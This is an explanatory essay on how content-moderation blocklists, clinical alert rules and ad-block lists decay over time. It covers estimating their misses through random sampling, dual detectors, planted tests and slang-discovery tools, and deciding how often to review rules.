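A sudden code change can have a gradual effect, as it did on the amiodarone alert, and language usually changes gradually too. If users replace a listed word over two years, its rule fires a little less each month, which looks the same as a decline in the harm. If the classifier mistakes a new word for a harmless one, it scores the word as harmless. A per-rule count with a fixed baseline may eventually show that the old word is disappearing, but it can't identify the replacement.

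Semantic shift may not change a rule's firing rate. If people use a listed word as often as before but mostly in a harmless sense, the rule fires just as often and its precision falls. New medical knowledge may not change the rate either. The warnings against cephalosporins could have kept firing at the same rate for years after research showed that most were unnecessary. To find a new word, somebody has to read a sample of the messages that the filter let through.

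## Measuring what the rules miss and finding new terms

In the example of 1,000,000 messages a month, the filter flagged 9,000 messages in both months, although its misses rose from 1,000 to 6,000. The misses were among the 991,000 messages it let through each month. That is too many to read, but a random sample of them is enough to tell the two months apart.

### Reading a random sample

Software picks messages at random from the unflagged traffic, and a reviewer decides which of them are harmful. The result gives an estimate for all the unflagged messages:

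estimated misses = harmful messages in sample ÷ sample size × unflagged messages

A sample of 3,000 should contain about three harmful messages in the first month and about 18 in the later one. Chance would rarely hide the difference, since about 99% of samples from the first month would contain seven or fewer and about 99% from the later month would contain ten or more. If reviewers find 18, the filter has missed an estimated 5,946 harmful messages. It caught 9,000, so its coverage is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 49% to 72%.

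A sample of 500 is too small. In the later month it would contain three harmful messages on average, but about 5% of the time it would contain none:

(1 − 6,000/991,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At one minute per message, reading 3,000 messages takes 50 hours. The estimate's precision depends mainly on how many harmful messages the reviewers find, and they need to find around 400 to get within about 10% of the true number. That would take a sample of about 66,000 messages in the later month and almost 400,000 in the first, so checking a filter that works well requires reading more messages than checking one that has decayed.

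### Making samples cheaper

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to content breaking a particular rule.

Pinterest saves money partly by sampling more of the items that are likely to be violations. Its software picks items with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety models. The estimate corrects for this, so an item that was ten times as likely to be picked as another with the same number of views counts a tenth as much. For the same number of labels, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples that ignored the risk score.

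The correction works even if the risk score becomes less accurate. In a simulation, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, though the confidence interval widened by up to 63%. But a safety model that doesn't recognise a new code word will give items containing it low scores, so the sample will seldom include them. When one is included, it will be weighted heavily and the estimate will jump. A sample meant to find new terms should therefore include some items chosen without using the score.

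Pinterest also uses a language model instead of people to label most of the sample, which cuts the cost per 1,000 labels by about 95%. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each rule, Pinterest can usually detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next.

When violations are rare, even a few false alarms by the labelling model distort the result. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 views go to violations. The model recognises 900 of these but also mislabels 0.1% of the other 999,000 views. It reports 1,899 violating views, nearly twice the true number. Someone who knows both error rates can correct for them:

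true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (coverage − false-alarm rate)

(0.1899% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%

To estimate the model's error rates, Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. It also retests the model on examples that specialists have labelled, because the model's accuracy can drift too. These checks still miss coded terms that neither the model nor the reviewers understand. Both will label the post harmless, and a larger sample won't help. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that "#3D" can refer to eating disorders may pass a post that uses it.

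### What the large platforms publish

Meta and YouTube publish estimates from samples of this kind. Facebook (2019) compared prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Facebook samples views, so a post seen a million times is a million times as likely to be sampled as a post seen once.

Companies also publish a proactive rate, the share of removed content that their systems found before any user reported it. For hate speech on Facebook, the rate had passed 97% by 2021, but Facebook (2021) acknowledged that it "doesn’t tell us what we are missing". If the systems find 970 posts and users report another 30, the rate is 97% whether 100 or 10,000 other hateful posts remain on the site.

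The table combines figures from Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| Share of views going to | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Videos that break YouTube's rules | 0.63–0.72% (late 2017) | 0.08–0.09% (late 2024) |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook | 0.10–0.11% (late 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (spring 2026) |
| Violent and graphic content on Facebook | 0.15–0.16% (late 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (spring 2026) |
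| Violent and graphic content on Instagram | 0.09–0.10% (late 2025) | 0.14–0.15% (spring 2026) |

The large fall in YouTube's rate suggests that its moderation improved a great deal, although the two figures are not exactly comparable. YouTube says that its early estimates covered only the last 28 days of each quarter, that it leaves out spam and livestreams, and that the ranges don't allow for reviewers' mistakes. The rate can also change when the rules do. It rose slightly in early 2025 because YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling and more videos then broke them.

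Meta attributes the rise in violent content to real-world events. If people posted about a third more of it and the filters caught the same share as before, prevalence on Facebook would rise by roughly as much as it did. The same increase could occur if the filters caught a smaller share, so prevalence alone can't show whether a filter has decayed. Prevalence also includes posts that Meta detected but removed too late, or that a reviewer wrongly left up.

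Some changes in reported prevalence come from changes in how it is measured. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because the company had changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples. Meta said in the same March 2026 announcement that it would use AI tools to measure prevalence in its next reports. The next report showed the fall in nudity on Facebook. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement, but some of the fall may come from the new way of measuring.

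These figures are also too coarse to show the effect of a single new term. YouTube's latest range is 0.01 percentage points wide, or one view in 10,000. A new code word that appeared in one of every 100,000 views would not visibly change that range.

### Comparing two detectors

A cheaper method uses a second way of finding harmful messages, such as user reports. Suppose that a list flags 600 harmful messages, users report 300, and 120 of these are the same messages. If the reported messages are typical of all harmful ones, the list's coverage of the reports is also its coverage overall:

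estimated coverage = 120 ÷ 300 = 40%

estimated total = 600 ÷ 0.40 = 1,500

Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations, by marking some animals and checking how many in a later catch have marks. Reviewers need to read only the 780 messages that the list or the users found, to remove false alarms before the count. The 180 messages that users reported but the list missed may contain terms that belong on the list.

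The estimate is too hopeful if both detectors find the same obvious cases. The following numbers would produce exactly the same counts:

| | Obvious messages | Disguised messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged by the list | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Reported by users | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Found by both | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The list actually catches 600 of 3,000 messages, or 20%, which is half the estimate. Users report one in five of the obvious messages but only one in 20 of the disguised ones, so messages that the list is good at finding make up too large a share of the reports. Uneven reporting like this is likely in practice. Dobi and colleagues note that some users don't report content they were looking for, and they found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and prevalence.

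The comparison can also overstate how much the list misses. If the list blocks messages as soon as it flags them, nobody can see or report them. The overlap between flagged and reported messages then shrinks towards zero, and the list appears to miss almost everything. The comparison therefore needs a list that flags messages without hiding them, or a second detector that checks the traffic before the list does.

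*Evolving Hate Speech Online* provides numbers for such a comparison, though it did not use them to estimate coverage. Its researchers ran their own hate-speech detector and an existing one, Moderate Hate Speech, on 76,378 Twitter posts. Their detector flagged 663 posts and Moderate Hate Speech flagged 678, with 598 flagged by both. By the calculation, each detector caught about 90% of the hateful posts, of which there were an estimated 752. Together the two flagged 743, so they would have missed only about nine.

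That is hard to believe, because both detectors learned from labelled examples of hate speech and probably have some of the same gaps. If 1% of the remaining 75,635 posts were hateful, that would add 756 misses and bring each detector's coverage below 50%. Checking a random sample of a few thousand of those posts would have shown roughly how many were hateful. Both detectors also flagged posts that weren't hateful. The existing one flagged a tweet about a disabled Black woman's inventions, and the new one flagged "typical sigma behavior".

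### Planting known cases

A planted test is a case with a known correct answer that somebody runs through the rules on a schedule and after every change. Running thousands of cases costs little, so most of the expense is in writing them and investigating failures. HateCheck, a widely used set for hate speech, has 3,728 cases in 29 categories, including harmless posts that test for false alarms.

Hospitals can do the same with invented records, called test patients. The amiodarone alert needs at least two. It should fire for a patient who has taken the drug for over a year without a thyroid test, but not for one with a recent test. A test patient aged two would have revealed the broken lead-test alert at the next run, instead of after 850 days. One aged two months would have caught the upgrade that suggested mammograms for baby boys, probably before it reached a clinic.

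But test cases go out of date just as rules do. If the Brigham had created its amiodarone patient in 2008, the record would have contained the drug's old code, and the test would have kept passing throughout the 39-month failure. To catch that failure, the test has to enter a new prescription through the same screen doctors use, with a start date more than a year in the past, so that the record receives the current code.

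A test's expected answer can also become wrong. A test using a fictional patient with a penicillin allergy would have kept counting the cephalosporin warning as correct long after research showed that it usually shouldn't appear. Language tests become outdated as vocabulary changes. HateCheck dates from 2021, so a filter can do well on it without recognising any insult invented since.

*Evolving Hate Speech Online* illustrates how poorly an old test measures detection of new words. Adding a list of hateful words to an existing classifier, Detoxify, raised its accuracy on HateCheck from 88% to 90%. Extending the list with newly found words raised accuracy only to 91%. The researchers had also used HateCheck to help clean the original list, so it was not an independent test.

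Reviewers can keep a test set current by adding every miss they confirm in a random sample. Scoring the new cases separately helps because a combined score can hide failures on them. If a filter gets 950 of 1,000 old cases right but only 20 of 50 new ones, its combined score is still 92%. The old cases remain useful because old tricks return, as happened after SpamAssassin releases dropped rules against rare spam.

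### Searching for terms that nobody has listed

All the methods described so far find misses one message at a time. Researchers have also built programs that search large amounts of text for words that should be on a blocklist.

Song, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation*, present JEDIS, a program for detecting drug slang. It starts with 46 unambiguous drug names, such as "cocaine" and "ketamine", from a report by the US Drug Enforcement Administration. The program finds forum posts containing these names and replaces each name with a blank. A small language model is then trained to predict from the rest of the sentence whether the blank stands for a drug. Because the word is hidden, the model can't memorise the list. A second part of the program uses the word itself, which helps with sentences such as "Oh boy do I love ketamine", where "Fridays" would fit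 equally well. The final score gives at least 90% of the weight to the context.

The training needs no human labels. For the test, two annotators marked the drug terms in 1,000 sentences from drug-related forums on Reddit and 1,000 from the forum of Silk Road, an illegal online market. None of the sentences contained any of the 46 names.

| Method | Precision (Reddit / Silk Road) | Coverage (Reddit / Silk Road) | Different terms found (of 178 / of 169) |
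|---|---|---|---|
| List of words used similarly to the 46 names | 89% / 79% | 24% / 33% | 32 / 39 |
| GPT-4o mini with detailed instructions | 43% / 39% | 79% / 79% | 129 / 137 |
| JEDIS | 67% / 58% | 62% / 69% | 101 / 113 |

JEDIS found about three times as many terms as the word list but raised more false alarms. GPT-4o mini found even more terms but was wrong more often than right. It is an old model, and current ones would probably do better.

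These results are weaker evidence about new slang than they appear to be, because most of the terms JEDIS found were missing from its list but had probably appeared in its training text. The Reddit posts date from 2008 to 2017 and the Silk Road posts from 2011 to 2013, and JEDIS had trained on unlabelled text from the same forums. The test that replaced opioid slang with the names of Pokémon characters came closer to imitating a new code.

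Precision would also fall sharply outside drug forums. In the Reddit sentences, one noun in ten was a drug term, and JEDIS wrongly flagged about 3.4% of the other nouns. If only one noun in 1,000 were a drug term on a general social network and the error rates stayed the same, JEDIS would correctly flag about 620 nouns per million and wrongly flag about 34,000, for a precision of under 2%. JEDIS is therefore better suited to suggesting words for a person to check than to blocking posts.

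To make such a list of suggestions, Song and colleagues scored each word by multiplying the number of times JEDIS flagged it by the square of the share of its uses that JEDIS flagged. A word flagged in 500 of 1,000 uses scores 125, while a new word flagged in nine of ten uses scores about 7. This ranking favours established slang, so anyone trying to find terms before they spread should also look at words whose scores are rising quickly.

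JEDIS still depends on its starting list. With only 23 of the 46 names, its coverage of the Reddit terms fell from 62% to 34%. Adding 18 terms it had correctly found raised coverage by less than half a percentage point. A person has to confirm such additions, since a wrong one would make the program search for the wrong contexts.

*Evolving Hate Speech Online* applies a similar idea to hate speech. The researchers started with 749 words from existing lexicons and searched a collection of posts for words used in similar contexts. They checked every candidate by hand and rejected 36%. The best version of the list grew to 1,433 words. If 36% of the candidates for that version were also rejected, someone had to judge about 1,070 words, which would take around 18 hours at one minute each.

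With the longer list, one simple classifier's coverage of hateful posts rose from 74% to 93% and its precision from 74% to 86%. Another classifier's precision rose from 69% to 90%, but its coverage fell from 77% to 70%. Adding words to a list can't reduce the number of posts that match it, but a classifier that uses the list can learn to give each match less weight.

The evidence that this method keeps up with changing language is weak. The researchers trained and tested both classifiers on the same collection of tweets, from 2016 and 2017, so the test contained no later language. They also report that older classifiers fell from 90% to 76% accuracy on this collection, and attribute the drop to changes in language. Differences in how people chose and labelled the tweets are a more likely explanation, because the study that introduced the older classifiers came out in 2017 and its collection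 is about as old as this one.

Both programs need a new term to appear in enough sentences to show a pattern. An ordinary word with a secret meaning is harder to find than an invented one. In 2016, users of the message board 4chan began replacing slurs with the names of technology companies, such as "Google" and "Skype". According to the adaptive lexicon paper, its method could expose this, but the paper does not include a test. Since most people who write "Google" mean the company, the new meaning would barely affect the results of a program that averages all uses of the word. The program would have a better chance of detecting it by analysing each forum separately.

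### How many misses come first

A random sample can find a new term only after the filter has missed it, usually many times. If reviewers read 3,000 of every 991,000 unflagged messages, each miss has a 0.3% chance of being read. A new term has a 50% chance of appearing in the sample after about 230 misses, and 95% after about 990. Doubling the sample halves the number of misses needed. A second detector, such as user reports, can be faster because one report is enough, but it also depends on a message that the filter has already let through.

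Planted tests can prevent a first miss when the operator's own change would cause it. A hospital can run its test patients on new software before installing it, and an AI developer can run stored prompts through a probe before releasing a new model. Moderators can also test a term's predictable misspellings on the day they add it to the blocklist, because many of the Instagram variants differed from a banned tag by one letter.

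To catch a new term before the rules first miss it, a platform has to find the term somewhere else. According to YouTube's *Singapore Code of Practice for Online Safety Transparency Report* (2025), its Intelligence Desk monitors news, social media and user reports for new kinds of inappropriate content. A moderator could also run JEDIS on a drug forum and add a term to the blocklist before it reached a larger network. Neither YouTube's report nor the two studies measured how much warning these methods give, and they give none for a term that users invent on the platform itself.

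## How often a rule should be reviewed

Reading samples, running planted tests and judging new terms all take staff time, so an organisation has to decide when each rule is worth checking. It can check rules on a schedule, wait for a signal or an event, or give each rule an expiry date.

### Three policies and how each fails

| Policy | What starts a review | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | A date in the calendar | A rule that breaks soon after a review stays broken until the next one |
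| Signal or event | An odd firing rate, a complaint, a software upgrade | Slow or silent decay gives no signal |
| Expiry date | The rule lapses unless somebody renews it | A rule that people still need lapses |

With yearly reviews, a rule that breaks at a random time stays broken for six months on average. Fixed schedules also slip when staff are short. Meta, for example, told its Oversight Board that how often it audits its slur lists depends on resources.

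US guidance for hospitals mostly ties reviews to specific events. ONC's *Computerized Provider Order Entry with Decision Support* (2025), from the government office that coordinates health software, tells hospitals to review alerts when the drug database or medical codes change. It also tells them to retest new and existing alerts in the live system after any change to the alerts and after major upgrades. Retesting when the drug code changed could have caught the amiodarone failure at the Brigham. The guide recommends a simulated test of the ordering system once a year, but only "periodic" review of alerts that interrupt clinicians, without naming an interval.

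A rule with an expiry date switches off unless somebody renews it. This suits a temporary rule, such as an alert about a drug shortage, but is dangerous for a rule that prevents serious misses. The flu vaccination alert in Portland failed in much the same way when it stayed off for two winters because nobody switched it on. A safer version sends the rule's owner a reminder and keeps the rule running until somebody decides whether to renew it, but that is a fixed-interval review.

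Organisations can combine these policies. *Multidisciplinary Development and Initial Validation of a Clinical Knowledge Base* proposes a full update every one or two years for a set of rules on chronic lung disease, partly because the main guidelines change yearly. Editors can correct errors in the logic at any time. *Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use*, the plan for a trial of alerts about blood thinners, calls for staff to check a random sample of alerts every quarter and update the logic at least monthly. Such a sample can reveal false alarms and wrong content, but to find missed cases, staff would also have to sample patients who got no alert.

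### A simple formula for the interval

The best interval depends on how much a review costs and how fast the rule decays. The following calculation is an illustration, not a recommendation for any real filter.

Suppose that a review costs K and restores the rule to its starting coverage. The rule then decays steadily, so that the monthly cost of extra misses grows by g each month. After t months, the extra misses cost gt a month. Over an interval of T months they add up to gT²/2, the area of a triangle with base T and height gT. Adding the cost of one review and dividing by T gives:

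average cost per month = K/T + gT/2

A longer interval makes the first part smaller and the second part larger. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−K/T² + g/2 = 0, so T = √(2K/g)

Engineers schedule machine maintenance in a similar way. *Standard model for maintenance interval optimization*, from the Norwegian university NTNU, divides the cost of a maintenance job by the time between jobs and adds the expected cost of failures.

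Suppose that a filter receives 10,000 harmful messages a month and starts with 90% coverage, so it catches 9,000. It loses 5% of that starting coverage each month, which adds 450 misses. If each miss costs 1 and a review costs 2,000:

T = √(2 × 2,000 ÷ 450) ≈ 3 months

The effort a review takes is expressed as an equivalent number of misses. If one miss matters as much as one minute of a reviewer's time, a review equivalent to 2,000 misses takes about 33 hours.

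| Review interval | Reviews, per month | Extra misses, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2,000 | 225 | 2,225 |
| 3 months | 667 | 675 | 1,342 |
| 6 months | 333 | 1,350 | 1,683 |
| 12 months | 167 | 2,700 | 2,867 |

If the filter decays four times as fast, g rises to 1,800 and the best interval halves to about a month and a half. The lowest possible monthly cost doubles to about 2,683.

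The square root also reduces the effect of errors in g. An operator who underestimates g by a factor of four will choose an interval twice as long as the best one, which raises the total cost by only 25%. A rough estimate of g is therefore good enough, such as one based on two random samples of unflagged messages taken a few months apart.

Lowering the cost of a review can justify much more frequent reviews. If automation cut that cost from 2,000 to 2, the best interval would be about three days. Nightly tests therefore make sense for SpamAssassin but not for a clinical guideline that takes hundreds of hours to check.

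### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula assumes that harm builds up gradually. If an alert that should reach 100 patients a month stops completely, yearly reviews will leave it broken for six months on average, and 600 patients will be missed. The monitoring method that Liu and colleagues tested took 3.3 days on average to detect known changes at its stricter setting, which would mean about 11 missed patients. Scheduled reviews would have to take place about once a week to match that delay. Sudden breaks therefore call for monitoring and for tests after every change, whatever the review interval.

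Rare but catastrophic misses barely change the average harm per miss. Suppose that one miss in a million does 100,000 units of harm and every other miss does 1. The average rises only from 1 to 1.1, and the best review interval shortens from 2.98 to 2.84 months. Reviewing the rule slightly more often won't prevent every catastrophic miss, so someone who can't accept even one needs a second safeguard that works when the rule fails.

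The formula also fails if each update prompts people to look for a way around it. Suppose that an update costs as much as 2,000 misses, and that once spammers adapt to it, the filter is no better than before. If each update prevents 1,500 misses before they adapt, it is never worth making. If it prevents 2,500, the operator should update again as soon as they have adapted. The three-month interval has no special value in either case.

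Not every update has this effect. In *Who Filters the Filters*, Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2018) studied EasyList, a public blocklist that ad blockers use to recognise advertisements by their web addresses. Some advertisers moved files to new addresses after EasyList blocked the old ones, but across all the new rules, the researchers found no general return to earlier block rates over the 74-day study.

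### Clickbusters and the work involved

In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center ran a competition called Clickbusters to review its clinical alerts. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes how doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff each chose one or more alerts and followed ten steps to review them. The steps included reading the alert's logic and history, looking at cases where users had dismissed it, checking the medical evidence, and testing any change before release. Winners received a "golden mouse" trophy and gift cards worth up to $250.

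In two rounds of about three months each, 24 participants reviewed 84 of the hospital's 419 alerts. They turned off ten, changed 42 and left 32 as they were. Weekly firings fell by 71,227, or about 15%, allowing for changes in how often unmodified alerts fired. The hospital's summary, VUMC (2022), describes these firings as interruptive, which can't be right because only about 43,000 of the 488,000 weekly firings interrupted anyone before the programme began.

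One unnecessary alert about chronic care management accounted for 57% of the total reduction. Each of the other 51 alerts that participants changed or turned off fired about 600 fewer times a week. A hospital that repeats the programme may therefore see a much smaller reduction if it has no single alert that produces as many unnecessary firings.

Clickbusters was also much better suited to finding false alarms than misses. Participants earned more points for alerts with a high "burden", which the organisers calculated from the number of firings plus ten times the number of interruptive alerts that users overrode. An alert that had silently stopped firing would have had the lowest possible burden. The study did not measure coverage or patients' health, so it can't show whether the changes caused new misses.

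The programme gives a rough idea of how long a review takes. The organisers spent about 120 hours preparing the training material and the data. Some participants spent as little as two hours, others 20 or more. The two rounds had 28 participants, counting people who took part in both twice. If each spent between two and 20 hours per round, the reviews took 56 to 560 hours, or about 0.7 to 6.7 hours per alert. Reviewing all 419 alerts at that rate would take between 280 and 2,800 hours, plus the time of the staff who supported participants and made changes for those who couldn't.

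Vanderbilt also reviews all its alerts routinely, but the sources disagree about how often. McCoy and colleagues report an annual or semiannual schedule, while VUMC says at least once every two years. Many hospitals could not do as much. Circle Informatics' *Best practices for preventing CDS malfunctions* (2018) summarises a study in which experts agreed on 47 practices for keeping alerts working, but acknowledges that not every organisation has the staff to follow them all.

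No published figures seem to exist for the hours moderators spend maintaining word blocklists. The closest measurement comes from EasyList, a filter list for ad blockers. Over nine years, five people made 77% of its changes, an average of about 1,600 a year each, although more than 6,000 people had registered on its forum. Half of all changes came within about an hour of the previous one. A list updated this often can still be vulnerable to losing two or three of those five people.

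Small organisations often depend on blocklists that other people maintain. In *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, one moderator of a small server praised a tool that automatically copies updates from shared blocklists, because the server's own team didn't have time. The tool reduces the time the team spends on each review, but it also copies any mistakes in the shared list. Another moderator in the study pointed out that some of the best-known lists were not designed to protect vulnerable communities.

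### Why old rules pile up

EasyList's maintainers added 124,615 rules in nine years and removed 52,146, or about 2.4 additions for every removal. Snyder and colleagues compared the list with the traffic from 10,000 websites every day for 74 days. Only about 10% of the rules for blocking or allowing web requests matched any of that traffic. The other 90% may still have been useful, because the test used one location in the United States and covered a small part of the web.

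Adding a rule usually solves a problem that somebody has just noticed, and the person adding it can see it work. Removing one brings little visible benefit, and whoever removed it may get the blame if the old problem returns. One more unused rule also slows a device by almost nothing, although tens of thousands can slow it a lot. An iPhone X took 0.24 seconds to prepare a list of 1,000 rules and 7.4 seconds for 40,000. Apple's software also limited users to 50,000 rules, so EasyList left little room for the extra lists needed to block advertisements in other languages. Old rules for one language could therefore reduce ad blocking in another.

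In hospitals, unnecessary rules use up clinicians' attention. Earlier research cited in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* estimated that one health system's interruptive alerts fired 53,106 times a month for inpatients and took about 71 hours of work, or only about five seconds per alert. The greater danger is that clinicians get used to dismissing alerts and dismiss an important one. Another study found that clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts.

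A hospital can't always remove an alert that staff dislike. Al Wahsh and colleagues found that 11 of the Mayo Clinic's roughly 1,500 interruptive alerts caused nearly half of all overrides. Of the eight they examined closely, four existed to meet regulatory requirements, and staff overrode those four between 86% and 96% of the time. The hospital may be able to change when such an alert appears, but someone would first have to check what the regulation requires.

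Often nobody knows who is responsible for a rule. The Mayo Clinic's panel of more than 30 experts was unfamiliar with an infection alert that staff had suddenly begun to override, and the team had to interview technical and clinical staff to learn why it existed. People who propose a new alert there submit a report on its value within three months of launch. The report is a sensible check for design faults, but it comes too early to find most decay.

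NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, used to review alerts only when a need arose. *Giving Your Electronic Health Record a Checkup After COVID-19* describes a new inventory that can send each alert's owner a link to the alert's details and firing rate. The owner records the result of the review, and a committee can see which reviews are outstanding. The group was only beginning to use the system, so the paper has no evidence on whether owners responded or found more faults.

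An owner also needs to know why a rule exists. Some moderators on decentralised social networks write a private note for each server they block. One said this makes the decision "justifiable, renewable, and reviewable". A later moderator can check whether the original reason still applies, which they couldn't do from a list of names alone.

### Retiring a rule without losing it

Age is a poor reason to retire a rule. Expiring EasyList's rules by age alone would have removed some of the most useful ones first. One of these, which blocks certain web addresses containing ".com/ads/", dates from September 2010 and matched 748,330 times during the study. Among rules that matched at least once, those on the list when the study began matched 6.14 times a day on average, compared with 0.65 for rules added during the study.

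A lack of matches is better evidence, but it takes a long time to collect. A rule that matches once a year on average, at random times, has about an 82% chance of matching nothing in 74 days (e^(−74/365) ≈ 0.82). A retired rule's target can also return, as happened when SpamAssassin's 2009 release missed a kind of spam that the 2007 release had partly caught.

Snyder and colleagues propose checking rarely used rules in the background. Their software checks each web request against an active set of commonly used rules before loading it, and against the remaining rules afterwards. If one of the remaining rules matches, the software returns it to the active set, so the first advertisement gets through but later ones don't. In their test, this kept over 99% of the full list's coverage and ran 62.5% faster than the most popular ad blocker.

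A hospital could similarly move a retired alert to silent mode, but somebody would still have to read the records of when it would have fired and keep its codes current. A rule against a rare but catastrophic harm should stay active even if it hasn't fired for years, because letting even the first case through may be unacceptable.
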